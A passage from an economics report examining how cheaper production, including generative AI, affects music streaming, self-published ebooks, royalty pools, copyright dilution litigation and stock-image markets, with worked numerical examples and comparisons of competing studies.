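where *y* is what the song will actually earn and *v* is the forecasting error. The label releases the song if the forecast exceeds the cost, *T*. When the cost falls to *T*′, songs with forecasts between *T*′ and *T* come out as well. If forecasts were perfect, each of these songs would earn less than the weakest song already on the market. Because forecasts contain errors, some of them earn far more.

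In a hypothetical set of 3,000 songs, 30 would sell 100,000 copies each if released, 270 would sell 1,000 each and 2,700 would sell 10 each. Labels can afford to release only 1,000 of the songs until costs fall, and then they release the other 2,000. For simplicity, songs in this example don't take sales from each other.

| How labels choose the first 1,000 | Songs selling 100,000 among the 2,000 added | Songs selling 1,000 among the 2,000 added | Total copies sold by added songs |
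|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Some skill | 10 | 120 | 1,138,700 |
| At random | 20 | 180 | 2,198,000 |

In every row, at least 90% of the added songs sell ten copies. When labels choose at random, the added songs come from the same quality distribution as the first 1,000, so tripling the number of songs triples the number of hits.

Real labels have some skill at predicting a song's appeal. To estimate how much, Aguiar and Waldfogel inferred each song's appeal from its market share, using 2011 sales of digital tracks in 17 countries. They used patterns from the previous year to predict the appeal of new American songs from facts a label would have known in advance, such as the artist's past sales and genre. These predictions explained 32% of the variation in that appeal.

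The value of a catalogue to listeners in their model is

surplus = (*M*/α) × ln(1 + *D*^(1−σ))

where *D* is the sum of exp(δ/(1−σ)) over all songs. *M* is the size of the market, α converts appeal into dollars, and σ measures how readily listeners substitute one song for another. The economists removed two-thirds of the new American songs of 2011 in two different ways. Removing those with the lowest *predicted* appeal cost listeners $10.09 million. Removing those with the lowest *actual* appeal, which corresponds to a shop with limited shelves, cost them only $0.51 million. The gain from unpredictable entry was therefore about 20 times the gain from shelf space.

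The ratio hardly changes with σ, and *M* and α cancel out, but it depends heavily on how well labels can predict. If predictions explained 43% of the variation instead of 32%, the ratio would fall to about 7.6. A label executive has also heard the song, while the statistical model doesn't use how it sounds, so 20 may well be too high.

The ratio compares equal increases in the number of songs, so it doesn't show how much cheap recording and online shops each delivered in total. Online shops expanded the choice far more than threefold. By the same model, access to all 2.2 million tracks on sale in 2011, instead of the 100,000 most popular, was worth $86.4 million. The extra songs that cheaper entry had made possible since about 2000 were worth roughly $43 million that year. The two sums overlap because many of the obscure tracks were products of cheaper recording. Both are small compared with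 $7 billion of recorded-music sales.

The argument works only if listeners can find the unexpected hits. Aguiar and Waldfogel cite their earlier finding that new artists and independent labels made up a growing share of the best-selling new music. Waldfogel has applied the same reasoning to books.

### How plays are spread over tracks

Most songs on streaming services get very few plays. Luminate, whose data feed the *Billboard* charts, counted 253 million tracks and 5.1 trillion plays worldwide in 2025 (*2025 Year-End Music Report*, 2026). The shares of plays below are the ranges consistent with its counts of tracks at each level of plays.

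| Plays in 2025 | Tracks | Share of tracks | Share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 million | 22% | 0% |
| 1 to 10 | 65 million | 26% | Under 0.02% |
| 11 to 1,000 | 103 million | 41% | Under 1% |
| 1,001 to 1 million | 29 million | 11% | 11% to 31% |
| Over 1 million | 554,000 | 0.2% | 68% to 89% |

This is extreme concentration by a relative measure, but the share of plays going to a fixed number of top tracks may have changed little. At Rhapsody in 2006, the top 10,000 or so tracks took 32% of plays. In 2025, about 12,300 tracks had more than 50 million plays each, and together they took somewhere between 19% and 40%, even though the catalogue had grown about 250-fold. The comparison is crude because Rhapsody served Americans, while Luminate's figures cover many countries with different favourites.

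The catalogue grew by 37.9 million tracks in 2025, and 86% of that growth was in tracks with 100 plays or fewer. But 1.9 million more tracks passed 1,000 plays than in 2024, and 6,800 more passed 10 million. Aguiar and Waldfogel's argument predicts this mix of many failures and a few successes. However, total plays rose by nearly 10%, which would have pushed some tracks over these fixed thresholds even without new releases.

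Listening may have become slightly more varied. According to Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026), English-language songs fell from 88.8% of American plays of the top 10,000 tracks in 2023 to 87.1% in early 2026. Independently distributed tracks also gained a little share among tracks with a middling number of plays. But these market totals can't show whether individuals are listening more widely. There is reason to doubt that they are, because the Spotify research on recommendations found that algorithms made listening less varied.

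### AI tracks in uploads and in plays

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes the most detailed figures on AI-generated music. In November 2025 it was receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 34% of all uploads. Wendel (2026) reported for the company, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that by October 2026 the number had risen to nearly 90,000 a day and that these tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days. They accounted for only 1% to 3% of plays.

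Many of those plays came from automated accounts, which fraudsters use to collect royalties on tracks they upload. Deezer judged up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent. If 85% were also fraudulent in 2026, genuine plays of AI music would be only 0.15% to 0.45% of the total.

Comparing AI music's share of plays with its share of uploads puts it at a disadvantage, because plays are spread across songs from every decade, while uploads are mostly new music. In the United States, tracks up to 18 months old get about 24% of plays. If Deezer's customers have similar habits, AI tracks get between 0.6% and 2% of genuine plays of new music, which is still far below their share of uploads.

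Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, which lowers their plays, and had excluded more than 42 million by August 2026. The Velvet Sundown, an AI project posing as a human band, shows how much exposure can matter. Its songs appeared in Spotify's personalized Discover Weekly playlists in 2025 and, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026), it gained millions of plays within weeks. Spotify has since stopped showing music from artists it labels "AI Personas" to people who haven't followed or searched for them. The label describes the artist's public identity, not how the music was made (Spotify, 2026), so a human musician who releases generated songs would not get one.

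In October 2026, Spotify said it had removed more than 50 million tracks from recommendations over the past year, and that it had deleted more than 75 million altogether (McNeal, 2026, *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*). These numbers are harder to interpret because they are counts of tracks, not shares of uploads or plays, and they combine AI songs with other spam.

Deezer detects AI music by looking for signatures that generators leave in the sound. Its tool recognizes output from popular generators such as Suno and Udio, and Wendel writes that engineers can add others if they have examples to train it on. The tool can also detect some music from generators it was not trained on. But if people upload 90,000 human-made tracks a day, wrongly flagging 1% of them would keep 900 a day out of recommendations.

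The 85% figure is the share of plays that are fraudulent, so it doesn't show how many uploaders are committing fraud. Deezer concludes that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud, but a few people with many automated accounts could generate most of the plays while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears. Deezer also sells its detection tool, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

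Many people have at least come across AI music. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57% of about 53,000 customers who joined from other services in October 2026 already had an AI track in their playlists. But one track was enough for a customer to be counted, much as one play was enough for an album to be counted on Ecast's jukeboxes.

### When added tracks take money from musicians

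Streaming services generally pay for music out of a shared pool. The service sets aside part of its revenue and divides it according to plays. If the pool is *P*, existing songs have *H* plays and added songs have *A* plays, the existing songs receive

*P* × *H* / (*H* + *A*)

An added track costs other musicians money if it gains plays without bringing in enough extra revenue to offset them, but not if nobody plays it. If AI songs attracted new subscribers, *P* would grow as well, and other musicians might lose nothing.

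In an invented example, a pool of $1 million covers 100 million plays, or one cent each:

| What happens | Plays of existing songs | Plays of AI songs | Existing songs receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI songs | 100 million | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Listeners switch 3 million plays to AI songs | 97 million | 3 million | $970,000 |
| Fraudsters add 3 million plays | 100 million | 3 million | $970,874 |
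| The service catches 85% of the added plays | 100 million | 450,000 | $995,520 |

AI songs displace existing ones when listeners switch to them. Musicians lose nearly as much in royalties when fraudsters add plays, even though their audience is just as large. Deezer excludes the plays it identifies as fraudulent before dividing its royalty pool, so musicians' losses depend much more on how many fraudulent plays it misses than on how many AI tracks are uploaded.

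The losses could grow. A study for CISAC, an international body of royalty-collection societies, estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. Deezer's current figures are far below that level, so the forecast would hold only if genuine demand for AI music rose very sharply or creators suffered heavy losses outside streaming.

Bigger royalty pools attract more fraud. Spotify's payouts rose from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, and its *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* lists mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks among the ways to exploit them. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'* describes tracks that run for just over 30 seconds, long enough for a play to earn royalties. An hour of 31-second tracks produces 116 paid plays, compared with 17 for songs lasting three and a half minutes. AI makes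 it easy to spread these plays over thousands of tracks, so that no single track looks suspiciously popular.

### Minimum-play thresholds and small artists

Since early 2024, Spotify has paid royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. The money that other tracks would have earned goes back into the pool for those that qualify. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026), Spotify said that 99.5% of plays went to tracks above the threshold. Qualifying tracks therefore gain only about 0.5%, while the rest lose all their Spotify royalties.

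At a third of a cent per play, a song with 900 plays would earn only $3 a year. But the rule applies to each track separately, so a musician with 20 such songs earns nothing from 18,000 plays, while a musician with all 18,000 plays on one song earns $60.

Deezer's system could cost small artists more. It gives a "double boost" to artists with at least 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 different listeners. If these artists account for 90% of plays and each of their plays counts twice, every 100 plays count as 190. Artists who get the boost would then earn about 5% more from Deezer than before, and those who don't would earn about 47% less.

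Believe, which owns the distribution service TuneCore, objects that such models amount to "taking compensation from rising artists to allocate it to top and established artists." Believe has a stake in this because it earns money from small artists, but the arithmetic supports its complaint. Others in the industry want Spotify to raise its threshold. A higher threshold would stop more spam from earning money, but it would also exclude more real musicians, and a fraudster who controls enough accounts could still push each track past it.

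Deezer is going beyond payment rules and plans to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody has played for several months, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*. Deleting an unplayed track doesn't leave more royalties for other musicians, though it might make the catalogue easier to search. It also means listeners can no longer discover the track later, and the chance of late discovery is part of the reason for keeping a long tail.

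### Are AI songs more of the same draws?

Cheap home recording helped listeners because some of the extra songs turned out to be very good. AI could do the same on a larger scale, but only if its best songs reach the same heights. The average matters less than the spread. Suppose that song quality follows a bell curve, and that a hit must be at least three standard deviations better than the average human recording:

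| Source of songs | Hits per million songs |
|---|---|
| Human recordings | 1,350 |
| AI songs with an average half a standard deviation lower | 233 |
| AI songs with the same average but 30% less spread | 9 |

An AI generator whose songs were worse on average could match human musicians by producing about six times as many songs. One whose songs were as good as human songs on average but more alike would need to produce about 150 times as many. Similar songs also compete for the same listeners, so even the hits would add less.

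Play counts suggest that AI uploads are currently less likely to attract listeners than other songs. In the first 24 weeks of 2026, the most-played track on Luminate's list of songs made wholly or partly with AI ranked 282nd in the world, and the fifth ranked 8,558th. If the tens of millions of AI tracks that Deezer has detected had the same chance of success as other songs, many more would rank near the top. The leading track, "Papaoutai (Afro Soul)", is a new version of a 2013 hit by the Belgian singer Stromae, so its appeal was already partly proven. However, the comparison is biased against AI tracks, because services hold back from recommending them and Luminate can list only songs that it knows involve AI.

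AI-generated songs do better in listening tests. In an earlier Deezer and Ipsos survey, people heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% failed to label all three correctly. This shows that generated songs can sound convincing, but not that people would choose to hear them again. The result also depends on the songs chosen. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so a success rate of 3% suggests that these particular songs were misleading.

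It is harder to judge whether AI songs are less varied. Generators learn from existing recordings, and a few of them produce much of the output, so songs could end up sounding more alike. But a user can also ask for an unusual combination of styles, generate dozens of versions and keep the best. In the 2026 survey, 54% of people expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic-sounding music to streaming services, but the survey measured their expectations, not the variety of the songs.

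Home recordings and AI-generated songs also differ in the effort behind them. Someone who records a song at home has usually spent hours on it and believes somebody might like it, whereas a person can upload generated tracks without listening to them. Someone who uploads tracks only to collect fraudulent plays isn't trying to make a good song.

Using AI for part of the work may be the closest successor to home recording. In Luminate's American survey, 54% of musicians and 35% of other people felt positive about generative AI tools in music, and 18% of musicians used AI to edit or remix existing music. Deezer's figures cover fully generated tracks, so they leave out most music made partly with AI.

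## Self-published books after ChatGPT

Quality is hard to predict in books as well as in music, so making books easier to write could also produce some unexpected successes. Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, had long let anyone sell an ebook at almost no cost, but a person still had to write it. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a large language model could do much of the writing.

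Two studies of how AI books affected Amazon's book market appear to conflict. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that AI books made readers slightly better off and did not stop established authors from publishing. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, found that genre novels without AI text were earning less than before.

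### Three times as many new ebooks

Reimers and Waldfogel counted new English-language ebooks by searching Amazon's catalogue for each month and category from 2020 to 2025. The monthly count stayed at about 100,000 until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Yearly totals grew a little less, from 1.29 million in 2022 to 3.08 million in 2025.

Growth varied a lot by subject. Travel had 9.1 times as many new titles in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022. Self-help had 5.3 times as many, romance 3.1 times, and literature and fiction only 1.3 times.

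Official book records missed the early part of this growth because many people who publish only on Amazon never get an ISBN, the standard identifying number for books. The number of new books with an ISBN fell between 2023 and 2024. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite trade figures showing that the number of self-published American titles with an ISBN then rose by 38.7% in 2025.

To estimate how many of the new books involved AI, Reimers and Waldfogel drew a random sample of 331,360 titles and ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The detector flagged almost nothing published before 2023, which suggests it rarely flags human writing by mistake. It flagged 23% of the books released in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. The number of new books without detected AI rose only from about 1.29 million in 2022 to 1.45 million in 2025, so books with detected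 AI account for roughly nine-tenths of the growth in annual releases.

### How much people read AI books

The two economists used the number of customer ratings as a proxy for sales. A book released in December has had less time to collect ratings than one released in January, so they projected each book's count to six years after release, using the growth they observed between February and April 2026. In separate data on Amazon ebooks, the correlation between the number of ratings and sales (both in logarithms) reached 0.6 about seven months after publication, which makes ratings a usable but rough guide to sales.

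By this measure, AI books attract 61% fewer ratings than other books released in the same category and month. They also have worse sales ranks and score 0.2 stars lower on average. However, obscurity is normal for new ebooks in general, and about half of all the sampled titles had no ratings.

Where releases grew fastest, the average new book received fewer ratings, but the book at a given rank, such as the 700th most-rated romance of the month, received more. Ratings did not clearly change among the top 200 new books in each category and month, while beyond rank 600, a 10% increase in releases was associated with about 12% more ratings at the same rank. If the head is defined as a fixed number of books, here the top 200, the tail of new books became thicker.

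The size of this effect is uncertain because the projection gives even unrated books a small positive number of ratings. When the economists used raw ratings and excluded unrated books, the average effect across ranks was less than half as large.

### Who uses AI, and whether others stopped writing

AI books do badly largely because less successful authors write them. Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author in eight narrow categories, including economics, sports biography and American travel. More than 40% of the books by people who first published after 2022 contained AI content, compared with about 10% of those by returning authors. Returning authors were more likely to use AI if their earlier books had been less popular.

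| Year of release | Fewer ratings for AI books, all authors | Fewer ratings for AI books, same author |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% | 35% |
| 2024 | 84% | 30% |
| 2025 | 78% | 29% |

The overall gap is narrowing, partly because better authors have started using AI. The economists attribute the improvement within each author's work to better technology, but that change, from 35% to 29%, is well within the margin of error. The remaining gap doesn't prove that AI made any particular book worse, because an author might write a favourite project without AI and use it for a quick sequel.

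Reimers and Waldfogel found that the output of established authors, those who first published between 2010 and 2022, was steady until the middle of 2023 and then rose above its earlier level. They used all 479,650 books released in the eight categories since 2008 and allowed for the usual changes in output over a career.

This is good evidence against displacement in the sense of authors writing fewer books, but we can infer little from it about their income. Authors who earn less from each book may write more to make up the difference, and some of the additional books were partly AI-written.

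### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the benefit to readers with a model in which each book has a score, δ, for its appeal to buyers. Buying nothing has a score of zero. In the simplest version, consumer surplus is proportional to

ln(1 + Σ*e*^δ)

where Σ*e*^δ adds up *e*^δ for every book on sale and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The exponential means that one appealing book can be worth many weak ones. The logarithm means that each addition is worth less when readers already have plenty to choose from.

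Suppose a shop sells 100 good books, each with a δ of −2. Each contributes *e*^−2, or 0.135, so the sum is 13.5 and the surplus is ln(14.5), or 2.68. A weak book with a δ of −5 contributes only 0.0067, about a twentieth as much as a good one. Adding 200 weak books raises the surplus to ln(15.9), or 2.77, a gain of 3%. Adding 200 good books instead raises it to ln(41.6), or 3.73, a gain of 39%.

The model also predicts sales, because the share of readers who choose a book is *e*^δ divided by (1 + Σ*e*^δ):

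| Change from the original 100 books | Add 200 weak books | Add 200 good books |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' surplus | +3% | +39% |
| Sales of the original 100 books | −8% | −65% |
| Average sales per title, all 300 books | −66% | −65% |

The new books that help readers most also do the most harm to existing authors. Average sales per title fall by about two-thirds whether or not existing authors lose sales, so a researcher has to look at those authors' books separately to find out.

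For the actual estimate, the economists used the fuller formula that Aguiar and Waldfogel had applied to music, in which σ measures how readily buyers substitute one title for another. The higher σ is, the less surplus an extra title adds. The economists took a σ of 0.443 from their earlier research, derived each book's δ from its projected ratings, and compared the surplus from all of a year's releases with that from only the releases made without AI. AI books added 0.4% to the surplus in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. With other plausible values of σ, the 2025 gain ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%.

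These gains imply that AI books made up 53% of the titles released in 2025 but received about 12% of the use. The same model implies that books without AI lost about 5% of the use they would otherwise have had. The estimate of readers' gains therefore already includes a modest loss for authors who don't use AI.

The 7% applies only to new books. It would be smaller if it included the millions of older titles that readers could also choose from. Unlike the 2000 and 2008 estimates for Amazon, the 7% figure has no corresponding dollar value.

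The model has other limitations that probably inflate its estimate of the gain. It counts a near-copy of an existing book as added variety. It also assumes that readers can consider every title, so it leaves out the effort of searching, which offset almost half the benefit of extra games on Google Play. Like the model of Chinese book sales, it counts every purchase as a benefit, even when a buyer finds that an AI-written travel guide lists restaurants that don't exist.

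In the January 2026 version of the paper, which did not use AI detection, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise readers' surplus by a quarter to a half. The May estimate covers only the contribution of identified AI books in a single year. Even so, the range of results is a reason not to put too much weight on the exact figure.

### What AI novels earn

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied sales rather than ratings, using a sample of 14,419 self-published ebooks in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales data through June 2026. The researchers bought the books, borrowed them or asked their authors for copies, then ran the full texts through Pangram, an AI-text detector.

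| Text detected as AI | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These sales cover each book's advance orders and about its first 90 days. On average, a book with more than 25% AI text earned about half as much as a book with none. Books with more than 50% AI text made up 15% of titles and earned 7.1% of revenue, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of a 25% threshold.

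Books classified as having a little AI text sold about as well as the average book. Some of them may contain no AI text, because the researchers put a book in this group if the detector flagged even one passage. Pangram's reported false alarm rate is 0.04%, but if that rate applied separately to 250 passages in a novel, about one human-written novel in ten would have at least one flagged passage. The group with more than 25% AI text doesn't have this problem.

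Novels with more than 25% AI text rose from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. A few sold very well. The most successful sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's commission. But AI novels were still less common near the top, making up 10% of the best-selling twentieth of titles.

AI also lets a single author make money from the tail by adding up small sales across hundreds of titles, as a shop does. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a press report about a romance author who released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold roughly 50,000 copies. That averages only about 250 copies per novel, but it could provide a decent living if each novel takes a day or two.

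Most authors who tried AI did not become so prolific. Of 824 pen names with at least one book containing more than 25% AI text, 311 published more per month afterward than before. Of the 385 that released further AI books, 287 published more per month. An author with several pen names is counted once for each, so these figures may understate how much the most productive people publish.

### Did AI books dilute the market?

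Chakrabarty and colleagues report striking growth figures that are hard to interpret. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the cumulative number of books released since the start of the sample grew 38.3-fold. The number of titles with at least one sale per quarter grew 19.2-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half.

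Much of this growth would have happened without AI. The sample begins in January 2023, so its first quarter contains only new books, and each later quarter adds more to the total. If authors had released the same number of books each quarter, the total would still have grown 13-fold over the 13 quarters. The observed 38.3-fold growth means average quarterly releases were about 2.9 times those of the first quarter.

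Revenue per book would also have fallen, because books usually sell best when they are new. Suppose authors release 100 books every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every quarter after that:

| | First quarter | Thirteenth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Books released so far | 100 | 1,300 |
| Revenue that quarter | $100,000 | $340,000 |
| Revenue per book | $1,000 | $262 |

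The catalogue has grown much faster than revenue, so revenue per book has fallen by 74%. Yet a new book earns exactly as much as a new book did at the start, so there has been no dilution.

The better test compares books at the same age. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured what each book earned from advance orders and its first 90 days, among books that sold at least one copy. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in six of the eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven. The second result matters more because an influx of poorly selling AI books can't lower the average for a group that excludes them.

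The timing fits dilution reasonably well. Revenue per book rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. By Reimers and Waldfogel's count, total ebook releases grew by only 5% in 2024 and by 67% in 2025. Books without AI can't explain much of the crowding, since there were only about 8% more of them in 2025 than in 2023. However, these counts cover all ebooks, and releases of genre fiction may have grown at a different rate.

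The fall could still have other causes. Readers might have spent less on self-published fiction for reasons unrelated to AI, or some of the better authors might have begun using AI and moved out of the comparison group. The researchers excluded books that never ranked better than 1.5 million on Amazon, but this probably doesn't explain the fall. Older books had more time to pass that rank, so the 2023 group should contain more books with weak launches, which would make a later fall harder to detect.

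Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared genres. Among books without AI text, the exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where revenue per book rose by 35%. AI reached this genre later than the others and made up less of it. We would expect this pattern from dilution, but it is one genre out of eight, and readers may have wanted more fantasy. The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, meaning they can't rule out that other differences between genres explain the result.

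Another comparison is weaker than it looks. Where AI books made up more of the catalogue, the share of the top 25 sales ranks held by books without AI text fell from about 88% to 63%. But because the number of places is fixed, an AI novel that attracts only new readers can push another book down the ranking without taking any of its sales. The rankings also include only books in the sample, so the top 25 in a small genre can include books that sell modestly.

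The effect on authors may also depend on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which lets readers borrow books without paying for each one. In genres with more books on Kindle Unlimited, the lead in share of sales that books without AI text had over AI books was 8.5 percentage points smaller. Perhaps subscribers are more willing to try an unknown book when it costs them nothing extra. The sales data don't separate Kindle Unlimited reading from ordinary purchases, so multiplying sales by price gives only a rough estimate of authors' earnings.

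Overall, the launch comparison supports some dilution of earnings in genre fiction. How much of it AI caused is still unclear.

### Why one study finds gains and the other harm

The two studies' findings are mostly compatible, because Reimers and Waldfogel estimated what readers gained, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measured what books earned. In the invented shop, adding 200 good books made readers much better off but reduced the original authors' sales by 65%. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that readers may benefit from more variety and lower prices.

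The findings on established authors are also compatible, because Reimers and Waldfogel counted releases, and authors can publish more books while earning less from each. If an author publishes 20% more books and earns 30% less from each, total revenue falls by 16%.

The studies also cover different books. Reimers and Waldfogel included ebooks in every category, even those that nobody bought. AI was especially common in travel and computing and less common in romance and general fiction, and an AI-written travel guide does little harm to a romance novelist. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked only at genre fiction with some sign of sales. Readers of genre fiction get through many similar books, and one novel can easily replace another.

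Differences in detection matter less for the disagreement, but they affect who counts as an AI author. Researchers who check only a 1,000-word preview can miss AI text later in a book, or label the whole book as AI because of its opening. The full-text study avoids both errors and can separate light from heavy AI use.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that the projected ratings of human-written books stayed roughly constant through 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a general fall in those books' earnings. The average could hide losses in genre fiction, or prices could have fallen while readership held steady. The projections could also be too high, because they are based on how older books collected ratings, and new books may now lose readers faster with so many others following them. Sales records for all categories, tracked over the same period after each release, would show which explanation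 is right.

### Amazon's upload limit and undisclosed AI

Amazon could reduce the number of new self-published books by limiting uploads, but its current limit does little. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a September 2023 news report that Amazon had capped authors at three new books a day. That allows more than 1,000 a year, five times the output of the romance author with 21 pen names. The cap might stop someone from uploading thousands of automatically generated books under one account, but it wouldn't affect a person who publishes one every week.

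Amazon also requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations. The rule applies even if the author edited the material heavily, but it doesn't cover "AI-assisted" work. Amazon doesn't pass this information on to shoppers, and readers weren't told whether any of the 14,419 novels in the other study contained AI text. Deezer, by contrast, keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations.

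Telling shoppers which books are AI-generated could change the results of both studies. If many readers would not knowingly buy an AI novel, some current sales depend on buyers not knowing, and the estimated gain to readers is too high. Disclosure might also return some sales to human authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that secrecy may help AI books, but they have no data to test this. An experiment could test it by labelling AI books for some shoppers and not others.

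The Authors Guild, a writers' organization, wants compulsory AI labels, but these would be difficult to enforce when authors use AI for only part of the work. In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, mostly self-published, 45% were using AI to assist with their work. If a label covered all of them, readers would learn very little from it about how much of a book a person had written.

### Market dilution in copyright law

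Dilution has become a legal question because AI companies train their models on copyrighted books. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts weigh four factors, including whether the copying serves a new purpose (which makes it "transformative") and how it affects the market for the original work (the fourth factor). Authors argue that a model can harm the market for their books without reproducing any of their sentences, by helping other people write competing books.

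In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria took this argument seriously in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case thirteen authors brought over the training of Meta's Llama models. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the decision, *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, the court considered three kinds of harm. It rejected two, finding that Llama did not reproduce a meaningful amount of the authors' text and that authors had no right to a monopoly over licences for AI training. The third was market dilution, which the judge thought would vary with the type of work.

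Meta won anyway. The order, quoted by Barry Sookman (2025), says that because Meta's use was highly transformative, the authors "needed to win decisively on the fourth factor", but they had not produced evidence of dilution. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that Chhabria called the decision "limited" and suggested that dilution could defeat fair use in a later case, even for a highly transformative use.

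Other judges may not agree. Days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another judge in the same district had also ruled that training on books was fair use but rejected the dilution argument (Troutman, 2025). The Copyright Office, however, had recently supported the argument in a report on AI training.

The first federal appeals court ruling on AI training came on September 29, 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, to build a search tool. Authors Alliance (2026) criticized the decision as a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. The decision may not help novelists much, because their complaint is about millions of new books by other people. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026)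 pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's tool did not generate text and competed directly with Westlaw.

The next big test is a group of cases in New York, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft by plaintiffs including the *New York Times* and a proposed class of authors. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outside groups and experts, at least 44 of which discuss dilution. The Association of American Publishers warned that its members could lose revenue and visibility to a flood of AI books. Kang's own organization, Authors Alliance, called this "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, can't use copyright to keep other people's non-infringing romances off the market.

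Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that individual copyrights are a poor fit for a speculative, collective harm. In response to the competition argument, Jane Ginsburg, a Columbia copyright scholar and a researcher on the genre-fiction study, and her colleagues argue that any liability comes from the mass copying during training that made the competing books possible, not from the competition itself.

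The genre-fiction study gives authors some of the evidence missing in *Kadrey*. Chhabria had asked whether AI books compete with human-written ones and how that affects sales, and the fall in launch revenue bears on both questions. The top-selling AI novels also shared more rare phrases with earlier books than other top sellers did, although the researchers say this doesn't prove any book was copied.

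But the authors would need to show more than a fall in revenue. Copyright law concerns the effect of copying their books, so a court might ask how many AI novels people would have published using a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text. If they would have published nearly as many, the copying caused little of the harm. Neither study estimates that number.

The evidence also comes from a different part of the market. The novels in the study are self-published, while the proposed class in New York includes famous authors such as George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. Reimers and Waldfogel found no clear change in ratings for the 200 most-rated new books in each category and month. Their estimate of readers' gains could even help the AI companies, because the court in *Kadrey* also considered public benefits when assessing the effect on the market.

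## Stock images and the variety of AI-assisted work

Researchers can test whether AI adds variety as well as volume by using software to turn each work into a list of numbers and measure how much any two differ. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) applies this method to a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license to illustrate their work.

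### When cheap images help a market and when they clog it

In their model, each potential producer makes one image with AI, makes one without it, or stays out. Each buyer who visits looks at one image at random and buys it if it suits. The chance that it suits is the match rate. More buyers visit when the match rate is high and the selection is large:

share of buyers who visit = average match rate + β × share of producers who enter

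Here β is the value buyers place on a large selection. Because the marketplace fixes the price, cheaper production brings in more images instead of lowering prices. AI's cost advantage determines how many AI images enter the marketplace, and its quality advantage determines how often they suit a buyer.

The economists' simulation has 4,500 potential buyers, 5,000 potential producers, a β of 1 and a 25% match rate for human images. Suppose that 1,500 people sell images before AI, and that afterwards 1,200 sell human images and 1,800 sell AI images:

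| Match rate of AI images | Buyers who visit | Total sales | Sales per image | Sales per human image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI images | 2,475 | 619 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 6% (worse than human) | 3,319 | 456 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 25% (equal) | 3,825 | 956 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 38% (better) | 4,163 | 1,353 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

If AI images are bad, the larger selection attracts buyers, but they so often find useless images that total sales fall by a quarter. If AI images are as good as human ones, total sales rise by more than half, though each image sells less often. Human images lose sales in every case in this example. In the full model, some human artists would then leave the market, and all of them would if AI's cost advantage were large enough.

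### What happened when AI images arrived

The marketplace, which Goldberg and Lam don't name, offers almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022 it announced that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them, and it began accepting them six months later. For legal reasons it kept AI out of pictures of real brands. The economists could therefore compare about 1,450 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks. Their method is called difference-in-differences:

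effect of AI = change in ordinary terms − change in brand terms

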